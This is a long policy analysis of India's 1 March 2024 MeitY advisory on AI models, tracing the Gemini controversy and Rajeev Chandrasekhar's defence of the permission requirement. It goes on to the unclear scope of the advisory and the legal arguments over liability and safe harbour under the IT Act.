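# Rajeev Chandrasekhar's defence of India's March 2024 AI advisory

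## The Gemini dispute and the advisory of 1 March 2024

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent internet companies what it calls an advisory, a two-page letter about artificial intelligence. One clause required companies to get the government's explicit permission before releasing "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models in India. Founders and investors objected, and on 4 March the ministry's junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, defended the advisory in two posts on X, saying which companies it covered and what it was for. MeitY dropped the permission requirement on 15 March.

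Chandrasekhar was Minister of State at MeitY from July 2021 to June 2024, as deputy to the cabinet minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. He had studied computer science and founded a mobile phone company before entering parliament. By early March 2024 he was also a candidate of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in that spring's general election. He now leads the BJP in Kerala and has sat in the state assembly since May 2026.

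India had no AI law when the letter went out, and the government had already changed its mind about wanting one. On 5 April 2023 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the government was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth, as Business Standard reported in *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). About two months later MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act. A news agency commentary published by Udayavani, *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), called this a "U-turn". On 20 February 2024, according to The Wire, an Indian news site, Chandrasekhar promised a first draft of AI regulations by June or July. Three days later he was in a public quarrel with Google, and the only law available to him was the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the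 IT Act) and the rules under it.

### Intermediaries, safe harbour and Rule 3(1)(b)

The relevant parts of the IT Act deal with companies that carry other people's material, which the Act calls "intermediaries". The Income Tax Department's copy of the *Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or who provides a service with respect to that record. Its examples include internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes, but not chatbots. Lawyers disagree about whether a company counts as an intermediary for text that its own model has generated.

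Intermediaries have a legal protection called safe harbour. Someone libelled by a stranger on a social network generally cannot sue the network if it has met certain conditions, whereas they could sue a newspaper that libelled them. Section 79 of the IT Act sets out these conditions (UNODC, *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, 2000). The company must either only provide access to a communication system, or else not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or choose or alter its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow the guidelines that the central government prescribes. It loses the protection if it helps in the unlawful act, or if it learns of unlawful material on its system and does not promptly remove it.

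The IT Rules, which MeitY issued in February 2021, set out what counts as due diligence. PRS Legislative Research explains in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* that the rules also created a class of "significant social media intermediaries", meaning social media services with more than a set number of registered users in India. These services have extra duties, such as appointing a chief compliance officer who lives in the country. The basic duties apply to intermediaries of every size.

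Rule 3(1)(b) of the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) sets out one of an intermediary's basic duties. The version in force in March 2024 required intermediaries to make "reasonable efforts" to keep eleven kinds of content off their services. Some were specific, such as obscene material, copyright infringement, impersonation, computer viruses and unverified online games. Others were very broad, including anything "harmful to child", anything that threatened public order or the unity of India, and anything that broke any law in force. One item covered misinformation, but only where someone communicated it "knowingly and intentionally". An April 2023 amendment had added to that item any statement about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as false.

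Bias is not on the list. "Defamatory" and "libellous" content was on it until October 2022, when the ministry removed both words while rewriting the rule. So by 2024 no item obviously covered a complaint that some text insulted a politician. Such a complaint had to be made under misinformation, public order or the catch-all about breaking any law.

### The complaints about Bard and Gemini

Chandrasekhar had invoked the rule against a chatbot once before. In November 2023 an X user posted a screenshot in which Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, declined to summarise an article from an Indian website and described the site as biased and unreliable. The site was OpIndia, which supports the government, according to Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* (2024). Chandrasekhar replied on 16 November that search bias, algorithmic bias and biased AI models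 were "real violations" of platforms' obligations under Rule 3(1)(b), as Mishra (2023) reported in *Platforms with algo biases not protected under IT rule*. He wrote that anyone with a grievance could file an FIR (a first information report, the complaint that opens a police investigation in India) and that section 79 would not protect the platform. Google did not respond, and the matter went no further in public.

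The argument over Gemini, Bard's successor, was much louder. In February 2024 an X user posted the chatbot's answers to questions about whether Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were fascists. Gemini replied that Modi had been accused of policies that some experts would call fascist, and cited the BJP's Hindu nationalism, its suppression of dissent, and its violence towards religious minorities. It called the question about Zelenskyy "complex and highly contested". It did not answer the question about Trump, saying only that elections are a fast-changing subject and suggesting Google Search. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024) gives these details. The Wire summarised the Modi answer as a "yes", which is too strong, because Gemini reported an accusation and attributed it to others, though without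 any of the hedging in the other two replies.

A journalist associated with the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" and urged the government to take note. Chandrasekhar responded within twelve hours, on Friday 23 February. He wrote on X that Gemini's answers were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) and also violated "several provisions of the Criminal code", and he tagged Google's accounts and his own ministry's. He did not specify which item of the rule or which sections of the criminal code he meant. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, an article on the election and misinformation, connects his charge with the April 2023 amendment on official fact-checks, but his post does not show whether he meant that amendment.

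Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy researcher, pointed out the same day that large language models (the programs behind chatbots, which generate text from patterns in their training data) are not deterministic, so the same question asked twice may get contradictory answers. The screenshots, with one reply per politician, are therefore weak evidence of a settled bias against Modi. This objection is weaker for the Trump reply, which refused to answer and sent the user to a search engine. That looks like a filter Google had placed on American election topics, and such a filter would probably produce the same contrast on a second try. If so, Google did treat the politicians differently, but by shielding Trump rather than by taking a view of Modi.

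A Google spokesperson replied on Saturday 24 February that the company had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini "may not always be reliable", especially on current events and political topics. This was an accurate account of how chatbots behave, but a less well-judged reply to an angry minister, who used the admission against Google. "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law," Chandrasekhar wrote in a post that The Tribune quoted, adding that India's "digital nagriks" (citizens) were not to be experimented on with unreliable platforms, algorithms or models. According to afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*, The Indian Express reported that the government was about to send Google a formal notice. A few weeks later, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer in India and elsewhere, "out of an abundance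 of caution".

### The letter, clause by clause

The advisory came six days after that exchange. It used the word "unreliable" but did not name Google or Gemini, and it opened with a general complaint that intermediaries and platforms were failing in their due diligence. Observers, including the law firm JSA in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, linked it to the Gemini row. Given the timing and vocabulary, it is hard to believe the two were unrelated.

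Formally, however, the letter continues an older campaign against deepfakes, meaning fabricated audio, images or video of real people. Its first sentence refers to an advisory of 26 December 2023, which MeitY enclosed. (JSA dates that advisory 23 December, but the ministry also gave the 26th in an answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), so the later date is more reliable.) The December advisory mostly required warnings to users. According to the official summary in Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), intermediaries had to tell users in clear language what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, at registration, at every login and at every upload, and make them aware of the criminal penalties. The advisory gave companies no reason to expect a licensing requirement.

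The new letter, the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), begins its list of duties with unlawful content. Companies must "ensure" that the use of AI models, generative AI, software or algorithms on their systems does not permit users to host or share anything that Rule 3(1)(b) covers, or to otherwise violate the IT Act. This is stricter than the rule itself, which requires only reasonable efforts, even if they fail. Oddly, the clause is about what users do with AI, whereas the offending text in February had come from the chatbot.

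Under the next clause, companies are to ensure that their systems "do not permit any bias or discrimination" and do not endanger the integrity of elections, whether through AI or otherwise. Voting in the general election began seven weeks later, on 19 April. MeitY did not define bias, and it had little in the rules to build on. "The IT Rules don't say anything about bias," Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told Scroll.in. The closest provision is probably Rule 3(1)(n), which requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights, including the right to equality. That duty is quite different from a ban on "any bias" in a computer system, which no language model could comply with.

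The letter also requires "explicit permission of the Government of India" to make "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, large language models, generative AI, software or algorithms available to users on the "Indian Internet". It does not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", and it specifies no office to apply to, no form, no criteria for a decision and no time limit for making one.

The same clause also covers disclosure. Before deploying such a model, a company must label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the model's output. The clause suggests an optional "consent popup" that tells users of the same weakness and that they presumably click to accept. If fallibility is inherent in the output of these models, then all of them are unreliable to some degree, and the permission requirement could apply to every one.

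The clause on notice to users adds the least to existing rules. Companies must tell users, including through terms of service, that dealing in unlawful information can lead to removal of the material, suspension or loss of the account, and punishment under the law. The IT Rules already required intermediaries to remind users of most of this at least once a year.

A longer paragraph on synthetic content covers any intermediary whose software lets people create or modify text, audio or video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake, which includes nearly every generative tool. MeitY advised these companies to label the content or embed a permanent, unique identifier in it. The sentence lists several alternatives, so it is unclear whether the identifier need only show that the company's software made the item or must also lead back to the user and the "first originator" of the misinformation.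 The IT Rules already contained a duty to trace first originators, but PRS Legislative Research describes it as limited to large messaging services, and to cases where a court or a competent authority has issued an order on specified grounds such as national security or sexual violence. Under the stricter reading of the advisory, the file would contain the tracing information from the start, without any order.

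At the end of the letter, the Ministry of Electronics and IT warned that non-compliance with the IT Act or the IT Rules could bring penal consequences for companies and users, including prosecution. The warning applied to breaches of the Act and the rules, not of the letter itself, a distinction that a startup founder reading in a hurry could easily miss. The ministry then "requested" compliance with immediate effect and an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" from each intermediary within 15 days, by 16 March. It did not at first publish the letter. The news site TechCrunch obtained a copy, and many of the people who objected to the terms learned of them from the press.

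MeitY addressed the advisory to "all intermediaries / platforms". "Intermediaries" was already a broad term, and adding "platforms" made the audience less clear because neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules explicitly define "platform", as the law firm Khaitan & Co noted in *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*. The IT Rules already had a category for large services, but the ministry did not use it. The advisory also did not include the exemption for startups that Chandrasekhar announced on X three days later.

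## Which companies and which AI models needed permission

The advisory went out on a Friday, and AI developers and investors attacked it on X over the weekend. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote, "What a travesty." TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* quoted both, along with Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI had built a language model for Indian agriculture and was training a low-cost one for crop pests and diseases. Desai wrote that he had been "such a fool" to think he could bring this work to India from San Francisco.

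The founders complained mainly about cost. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) quotes the view that the rule would leave the field to "giant corporations who can afford additional resources for testing" and for government approval. Bindu Reddy, who runs the American company Abacus AI, predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through", according to Hindustan Times' *AI advisory not applicable to startups?*. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) reports that others warned of a new "license-raj", the system of industrial permits that India mostly dismantled in 1991, and one X user called the advisory an "AI Salt Tax", after the colonial tax that Gandhi marched against.

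A few people in the industry were calmer. Aakrit Vaish, co-founder of the Indian chatbot company Haptik, blamed poor communication in an election year. Atul Mehra saw an opportunity for local developers, which makes sense only if the requirement burdened foreign companies more than Indian ones, but the letter did not distinguish between them.

### The first post of 4 March

Chandrasekhar answered on Monday. In his first post, he wrote that the advisory was aimed at "Significant platforms" and that seeking permission was "only for large platforms" and not for startups. He said the advisory was "aimed at untested AI platforms from deploying on Indian Internet". He described permission, labelling and consent as an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers might otherwise sue, and said that government, users and platforms shared the goal of safety and trust on India's internet.

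Chandrasekhar's post is not entirely clear, but "will not apply to startups" most naturally refers to seeking permission, so startups would still be subject to the labels, the ban on bias and the status report. A second post later that day supports this reading. As Inc42 (2024) quotes it, he advised anyone deploying "lab level /undertested" AI to use labels and explicit consent, and only a "major platform" to take permission as well. Most newspapers, however, reported that startups were exempt from the advisory. The Free Press Journal's *AI Advisory Applicable To Big Platforms, Not On Start-Ups* is typical. A startup that read only such headlines could have missed several duties that the minister probably still expected of it.

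### "Significant platforms"

The law did not define "platform", so commentators looked for the nearest category in the IT Rules. Sinha settled on the significant social media intermediary, and datenschutz notizen's *A tale of two advisories* (2024) called this a logical assumption. Mondaq's *Compliances by an intermediary* describes a social media intermediary as one that "primarily or solely enables online interaction between two or more users" and lets them create, share or modify information. Such an intermediary becomes "significant" above 5 million registered users in India, a threshold the government set in February 2021. That threshold is low for a country of India's size. The Tribune's report on it put Twitter, a small service by Indian standards, at 17.5 million account holders and WhatsApp at 530 million users.

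If Chandrasekhar meant this category, the ministry could easily have named it. MeitY's *Requesting details of compliance* (2021), a letter sent in May of that year, was addressed to "All Significant Social Media Intermediaries", while the 1 March letter was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms".

The category also fits chatbots badly, because the definition requires interaction between two or more users and a person using ChatGPT is talking to a machine. Hindustan Times' *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar* made this point on the day of the post, and added that it was unclear whether the status of YouTube or Facebook extended to their parent companies' AI tools. On a strict reading, Chandrasekhar's clarification would therefore have exempted ChatGPT and perhaps Gemini, whose answer about Modi had started the dispute. He can hardly have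 intended that, and more likely meant "large" in the everyday sense, which clearly covered Google and OpenAI but gave mid-sized companies no numerical threshold.

An older question was whether a chatbot's maker is an intermediary of any kind. It was still unresolved in November 2025, when a government committee recommended clarifying how the IT Act classifies generative AI, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY may have added "platforms" to its letter to avoid this problem, but it didn't use the word throughout. Hindustan Times noticed that the paragraph on labelling synthetic content mentions only intermediaries, and the request for a status report does the same. A chatbot company that was a "platform" but not an intermediary would therefore have needed permission for an unreliable model, but would have had no duty to label its deepfakes or send a status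 report.

### "Startups"

The Internet Governance Project observed that the 1 March text does not differentiate by size, so the distinction for startups came only from the post. Desai, who had been in despair two days before, welcomed the post ("A good start") and immediately asked what revenue and user numbers would define a startup. Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term* (2024) quotes his request. India's industry department defines startups for tax breaks and similar benefits, based partly on age and turnover, but Chandrasekhar did not refer to that definition.

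A company can be both a "large platform" and a "startup", or neither. The law firm AZB & Partners pointed out in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) that a startup can have a very large user base. A twenty-year-old software company with two hundred employees is neither, and the post did not make clear whether it needed permission.

Many startups build their products on another company's model, and the exemption also protected them less than it seemed to. For example, a startup that built a tutoring chatbot on a model from OpenAI or Google would not itself need permission under the post, but its chatbot would stop working in India if the government refused permission for the underlying model. Neither minister said whether the developer of a model, the company offering it to users, or both would have to apply.

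### "Untested"

Chandrasekhar used the word "untested", but the letter used "under-testing / unreliable". The terms differ in meaning, and "under-testing" is itself unclear. ANI's *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety* (2024) took it to cover models that are "currently being tested" or in beta, meaning an early public version. The Internet Governance Project and Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, instead wrote "under-tested", which suggests too little testing. The first reading would cover a careful public beta but not a finished product that a company shipped after a week of checks. Of these two, the second reading would cover only the finished product.

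"Untested" is narrower than either. Taken literally, it would cover almost nothing, because a large company does not release a model that no one has tried. The first post also dropped "unreliable", the broadest word in the clause. A model that its maker had tested for months but that still made things up therefore needed permission under the letter but apparently not under the post. The second post then mentioned "error prone platforms", which brings unreliability back in.

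Neither post supplied the criteria missing from the letter. Hasgeek, which hosts forums for Indian software developers, gathered complaints from developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts to submit to the ministry. *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory* (2024) lists, among other gaps, the lack of standards for testing a model for bias or for its effect on elections, and the lack of any way to measure "fallibility". Sinha adds that "undertested" and "unreliable" have no clear meaning in the scientific literature either. Researchers measure how often a model errs on a given set of questions, but somebody still has to decide how many errors are too many, and on which questions.

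One way to make the clause workable would be to let developers judge their own models. *India Warns Devs*, a newsletter item, reads it this way, as a rule for models that "their developers consider unreliable or still in testing". The letter neither supports nor excludes this reading. But it would have given developers a reason to hide their doubts. Google, which had just admitted publicly that Gemini might not always be reliable, would have had to apply for permission, while a less candid competitor could have said nothing and launched.

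### Vaishnaw's different line

On the same Monday, the cabinet minister, Vaishnaw, also limited the advisory's scope. ANI quotes him as saying that it was "applicable to the models who are being posted on social media platforms", and not to people working on AI "in sectors like healthcare or agriculture". The Wire (2024), relying on the business site Moneycontrol, reports that he exempted "platforms" in those two sectors and included "social media platforms". The versions differ slightly, since a model offered through a social network is not itself a social network. He doesn't mention size in either version.

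Chandrasekhar sorted companies by size, and Vaishnaw sorted them by line of business. According to Chandrasekhar, the permission requirement did not cover a small social media app with an experimental chatbot, but it did cover a medical tool from a large company. Vaishnaw's account reversed both results. Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms* combined the two accounts and credited Vaishnaw with exempting startups as well, though the remarks it quotes from him concern only sectors. AZB & Partners read Vaishnaw as limiting the advisory to significant social media intermediaries, and write that MeitY officials later affirmed this. That reading would bring the two ministers' positions closer, but Vaishnaw's reported words contain no user threshold.

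Vaishnaw also contradicted himself. NewsDrum's *Not good for society to make untested AI model public* reports that he said the same day that no untested AI model can be made public, which would rule out exempting any sector. He said the advisory was meant to protect citizens and the democratic process. The exemption for health is hard to reconcile with protecting citizens, since a wrong dose can injure a patient in a way that a rude answer about a politician can't, but it fits much better with protecting the democratic process.

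### Five cases

The table applies the three accounts to five products. The letter column assumes that the company counts as an intermediary or a "platform". "If unreliable" is short for "if under-testing or unreliable", though the meaning of those terms is unclear.

| Product | The 1 March letter | Chandrasekhar's first post | Vaishnaw's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Yes, if unreliable; Google had conceded that it may be | Yes, if "untested"; whether it was is undecided | Undecided: not a social network, but evidently on his mind |
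| ChatGPT | Yes, if unreliable | Undecided: large, but not a social media intermediary | Undecided, for the same reason |
| Small Indian startup's chatbot, built on another firm's model | Yes, if unreliable; who applies is undecided | No, though the model's maker might need it | Probably no, unless it runs on social media |
| Ola's Krutrim | Yes, if unreliable | Undecided: a startup with a billion-dollar valuation | Undecided |
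| Large company's medical tool | Yes, if unreliable | Yes, if "untested" | No |

Vaishnaw's complaint about companies that released a model and then apologised for not testing it enough shows that he had Gemini in mind. Hindustan Times' *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment* reports that he had said a week earlier that Gemini's models must be "properly trained". It would be odd if his limit to social media excluded Gemini, his own example.

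It was also unclear whether the rule applied to Gemini and ChatGPT, which were already available in India. The letter refers to the "use" of such models and their "availability", which seems to include existing products. Chandrasekhar spoke of "deploying", and Vaishnaw of testing a model "before launching", which sounds more like a rule for new releases. Nobody explained whether companies had to withdraw existing products while they waited for permission.

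Krutrim is the hardest case. The founder of the ride-hailing company Ola had started it less than a year before, and it offered a chatbot as a domestic alternative to ChatGPT. According to the Internet Governance Project, users soon found its answers full of errors and made-up information, but this caused far less fuss than Gemini had. When Hindustan Times asked it the question about Modi, Krutrim replied that its knowledge of the topic was limited. Yet it gave detailed answers to similar questions about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler, and called the former prime minister Indira Gandhi "more of an authoritarian leader" than a fascist. Chandrasekhar had denounced Google for this kind of uneven treatment, though in Krutrim's case it favoured the current prime minister. A newspaper report from the weekend of the backlash, *Govt nod, user consent must for GenAI models* (Grover, 2024), listed Krutrim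 with Gemini and ChatGPT among the products affected. After Monday's post, Krutrim could plausibly call itself a startup. The Internet Governance Project objected that a size limit does nothing about the harms smaller systems cause, and that objection applies to Krutrim.

### Who received the letters

The list of recipients might show whom the ministry had in mind, but reports of it conflict. The recipients of the 15 March letter, which replaced the first, are clearer because Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) and Inc42 name the same eight. Three of them (WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook) belong to Meta, so the letter went to six companies, though reports often speak of eight. The others were Snap, Twitter, the Indian social network ShareChat, Google together with YouTube, and Microsoft together with LinkedIn. Both lists mark Google "(for Gemini)" and Microsoft "(for OpenAI)".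 Inc42 adds that Adobe, Krutrim and Sarvam AI, an Indian startup that builds language models, did not get the letter.

Sources give at least three accounts of who received the 1 March letter. Business Today and datenschutz notizen name the same eight recipients. Hindustan Times reported at the time that Google, Microsoft and Adobe were among the recipients. Swarajya, drawing on The Indian Express, reported that the notice went to "all intermediaries including Google, OpenAI" on the Friday evening.

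The reports probably conflict less than they seem to. The letter is addressed to "all intermediaries", and a reporter with a copy could easily assume that all of them received it. OpenAI may appear on one list and not another because the ministry wrote to Microsoft, its largest investor, in its place. The difference over Adobe is harder to explain. Either Adobe received the first letter but not the second, or one of the reports is wrong. Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024) says instead that the first letter went to everyone and that the second kept the permission requirement for the eight. It is wrong about the second letter, which was sent on 15 March and dropped the requirement altogether. Both letters most likely went to much the same group of large companies, though it is uncertain whether Adobe received the first. None of these reports names a small startup as a recipient of either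 letter.

This is decent evidence that Chandrasekhar was describing what the ministry intended, rather than inventing an exemption under pressure. A ministry that meant to license every chatbot in the country would presumably have written to Krutrim and Sarvam, and the notes "(for Gemini)" and "(for OpenAI)" suggest that officials saw chatbots as a matter for the big social media and technology groups. ShareChat was the only Indian company on a list of otherwise American ones, which also supports his account, although its inclusion shows that a company that began as a startup could be "significant".

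Sending a letter to only some companies does not limit it to them, though. Ahlawat & Associates' *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent* reports that the ministry sent the second letter to eight recipients, but that it applied to all intermediaries using AI. Companies that had not received the first letter could not tell from its text whether they owed the ministry a status report, and Hasgeek's contributors asked whether they did. They also asked whether a minister's posts could settle the matter when the ministry had announced nothing officially. MeitY could have written the minister's limits into the new letter on 15 March, but it again addressed the letter to all intermediaries and platforms and, as AZB & Partners noted, left out all his clarifications.

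## The case for asking permission

Chandrasekhar made his argument for the permission requirement piecemeal, in a statement of 2 March 2024, his two posts of 4 March and other remarks from the same period. He claimed that untested AI does not belong on the public internet, that companies are already liable for the unlawful things it produces, and that permission, labels and user consent protect those companies from lawsuits. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the claim about lawsuits is by far the weakest.

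### Testing before release

Chandrasekhar compared launching an untested model to trying out a new car on a public road, and said companies should test in a sandbox. In programming, a sandbox is a sealed-off environment where software can fail without damaging anything outside it. In regulation, it is a supervised trial in which a company offers a new product to a limited number of real customers, often with some rules relaxed. India's central bank published a framework for such trials of financial products in 2019. Chandrasekhar could have meant either kind of sandbox, but the 1 March letter didn't set one up. A company with an unfinished model could ask for permission to release it in India, or keep it off the Indian market.

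People outside the Indian government also find the car comparison appealing. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute remarked that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). But Wachter wanted transparency about what the system could do, which Google could have provided by publishing its test results. Vaishnaw did not call for a licence either when he made the comparison. The Wire reports that he described the advisory as telling companies to "test your model before launching".

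By contrast, Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer and newspaper columnist, defended early release. Matthan (2024) wrote *Learning from Failure* in response to the government's statements about Gemini, and did not mention the advisory. He argued that an invention usually improves only after it leaves the laboratory, because ordinary people use it in ways its makers never imagined. He wanted entrepreneurs to be free to make some mistakes "without any fear of consequences".

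Matthan's main example is aviation. After an Air France airliner stalled at high altitude in 2009, the investigation led to better airspeed sensors and new procedures for recovering from a stall. After an Asiana Airlines crash in 2013, pilots got more training on autopilot and more practice in flying by hand. In both cases the industry learned from one company's accident. He wanted something similar for AI, and suggested expanding the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures and near-failures, into an international system.

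Matthan's aviation example strongly supports shared reporting of failures. It gives much weaker support for early release, because regulators certify an airliner before it carries any passengers, as well as investigating accidents afterwards. Airlines also face consequences for a crash, since they have to compensate the families. The two accidents Matthan cites killed 231 people. A chatbot's rude answer about a politician does far less harm, which is a better argument for tolerating early release than the aviation record.

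How much testing can achieve before release depends on the fault. A test track is enough like a road to reveal most of what is wrong with a car. A chatbot's users type millions of things that its makers did not think of, so a private trial will miss many of the resulting errors. But any tester in India would probably have tried something like the question about Modi early on, and would have had no standard for deciding whether Gemini's answer was a fault.

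The argument for testing does not by itself justify requiring permission, because somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and the letter gave that decision to the government without any criteria. Two practising advocates, Ravi Singh Chhikara and Vaishali Chauhan, objected in The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information* that officials could favour models whose answers suited them, hold back the rest, and might also dictate the wording of the warning labels. They had no example of such abuse, but the requirement lasted only two weeks. Their worry was still reasonable, because an election was a few weeks away and the affair had begun with a chatbot's answer about the prime minister. Chandrasekhar denied that the government wanted control, but said that allowing "any and every platform" on the internet was not healthy, according to ThePrint's *Govt asks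 AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI*.

He had some support outside government. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, called the advisory "timely" because it tried to contain premature deployment. But CeRAI's *Beyond the AI Advisory* also criticised the advisory's lack of clarity and called for more consultation.

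### Existing liability

In the same remarks of 2 March, Chandrasekhar called the Gemini episode "very embarrassing" and said that describing a platform as under trial was "certainly not an excuse to escape from prosecution". He added that "nobody can escape accountability by apologising later". He advised companies to disclose that a product was error-prone and to get consumers' consent before deploying it. As quoted by ThePrint, he did not advise them to ask the government for permission, although the government had demanded this in its letter the day before.

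Chandrasekhar made the same point more irritably in the second of his 4 March posts, complaining of "noise and confusion" from people who should have known better and adding a shrugging emoji. He reminded companies that platforms already face criminal liability, and lose safe harbour, where unlawful content is involved. According to Sinha's summary of the post, a platform that put under-tested AI on the public internet could protect itself from those liabilities by seeking permission first.

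A month before the advisory, Chandrasekhar told the Rajya Sabha that MeitY had warned social media platforms that they could be prosecuted if prohibited content, including deepfakes, appeared on their services. In March he applied the same warning to text generated by a company's own program.

He was right in general, since the IT Act has no exemption for beta versions and a company that libels somebody cannot escape liability by saying that its software was unfinished. But Rule 3(1)(b), which he said Gemini had broken, may not cover chatbots. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Scroll.in that the rule concerns third-party information, which is material that an intermediary hosts for someone else. In his view, a chatbot is not passing on anyone else's information, because it learns from millions of people's opinions and then composes an answer. The Internet Governance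 Project noted that the IT Rules do not explicitly count AI models as either intermediaries or publishers, and doubted that the government's reading would survive a court challenge.

The government's description of the rule mostly favours Narendran. An answer in the records of the Parliament of India states that platforms must ensure that "their users do not use their platforms" to share prohibited content. The text of the rule supports Chandrasekhar a little more, because it asks an intermediary to make reasonable efforts "by itself" as well as to restrain its users. Scroll.in's *Only 'large platforms' need Centre's permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024) accordingly describes it as a duty on intermediaries not to host or publish such material. But the duty applies only if the company is an intermediary.

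Narendran's argument doesn't clear Google of liability, however. If Gemini's words are Google's own, Rule 3(1)(b) does not apply to them, but neither does safe harbour, so Google is responsible for them. If the words count as somebody else's, the rule applies, and Google can claim safe harbour as long as it met the conditions. Chandrasekhar's claim that companies are already liable is therefore strongest if Gemini's words are Google's own, although in that case he cited the wrong rule.

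The government still treats chatbots as a safe harbour matter. In January 2026 it warned X that the company could lose safe harbour over sexualised images made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot. Whalesbook's *India Warns X* covers the episode. Elon Musk, who controls X, responded that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which treats the output as the user's. The IT Rules fit this case better than Gemini's, because X is plainly an intermediary for what people post there.

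An intermediary that breaches Rule 3(1)(b) loses its safe harbour, but someone must still show that the content broke another law, so even a clear breach would not by itself have made Google liable. Bias, the main complaint about Gemini, is not in itself an offence, and the rules do not mention it. Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation told Scroll.in that the government could amend the rules to forbid bias, but asked how anyone would detect it. Prakash thought that a person who asks a chatbot whether a politician is a fascist really expects it to share her moral views.

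Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology policy site Medianama, raised a different objection. He said that a conversation with a chatbot is private, and that the user made Gemini's answer public by posting the screenshot. This matters more for a charge of disturbing public order than for libel, where telling one other person is generally enough.

### The "insurance policy"

Chandrasekhar's first post grouped permission with labels and consent as an "insurance policy", as if all three protected a company from lawsuits by its customers. Sinha asked what legal provision would let the government offer extra protection to a platform that was supposedly breaking the law. Chandrasekhar did not name one, and the likely candidates are not promising.

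Section 79 of the IT Act protects companies from liability only for other people's content, and government permission is not a condition of that protection. A company could perhaps cite permission as evidence of due diligence. But if a chatbot's answers are the company's own content, section 79 does not protect it, with or without permission.

The Consumer Protection Act of 2019, which lets consumers claim compensation for defective products and deficient services, has no exception for government approval either. The exceptions to product liability in Section 87 include cases where the buyer misused or altered the product, or where the danger is obvious or commonly known. Chandrasekhar's own comparison with cars weakens his argument, because a car model has to pass official tests before it goes on sale in India, and the manufacturer can still be liable when the brakes fail.

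Permission might have been more useful against a prosecution. A company could have argued that it had acted openly and in good faith, and MeitY would have looked foolish pressing for charges over a model it had approved. But the police in India answer mainly to state governments, and the BJP's opponents ran several of those in March 2024. Anyone can complain to the police, and Chandrasekhar himself had invited aggrieved users to do so over Bard. The ministry's permission would not have stopped the police in Chennai, for example, from opening an investigation.

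Section 84 of the IT Act bars suits and prosecutions over things done in good faith under the Act, but it protects the government and its officers, not the companies they deal with. Hindustan Times asked whether users could sue the government for permitting a chatbot that harmed them. They probably could not if the ministry had acted in good faith and within the Act, so permission would have protected the ministry better than the company that asked for it.

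Sinha also asked why startups should go without this insurance. If permission protects a company, exempting startups leaves unprotected the firms least able to pay for a lawsuit. The founders who welcomed the exemption saw permission as a burden, which it must have been if the exemption was a favour. The best reply is that startups could still use labels and consent, which Chandrasekhar's second post recommended to everyone. That is fair, but it means a company could get useful protection without asking the ministry.

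The risk was also smaller than "insurance" suggests. Most people were using chatbots without paying, and Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* that the Consumer Protection Act does not cover free services. By August 2026 they had seen no AI-related consumer case in the Indian courts. They suggest that weak technical capacity in enforcement agencies and low public awareness may explain this, so the lack of cases is poor evidence that nobody was harmed.

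### A wrong answer about medicines

Suppose MeitY had permitted a large company's chatbot, and the company had put a warning on every answer and a consent popup at the start. A woman who pays for a subscription asks whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can, and she ends up in hospital.

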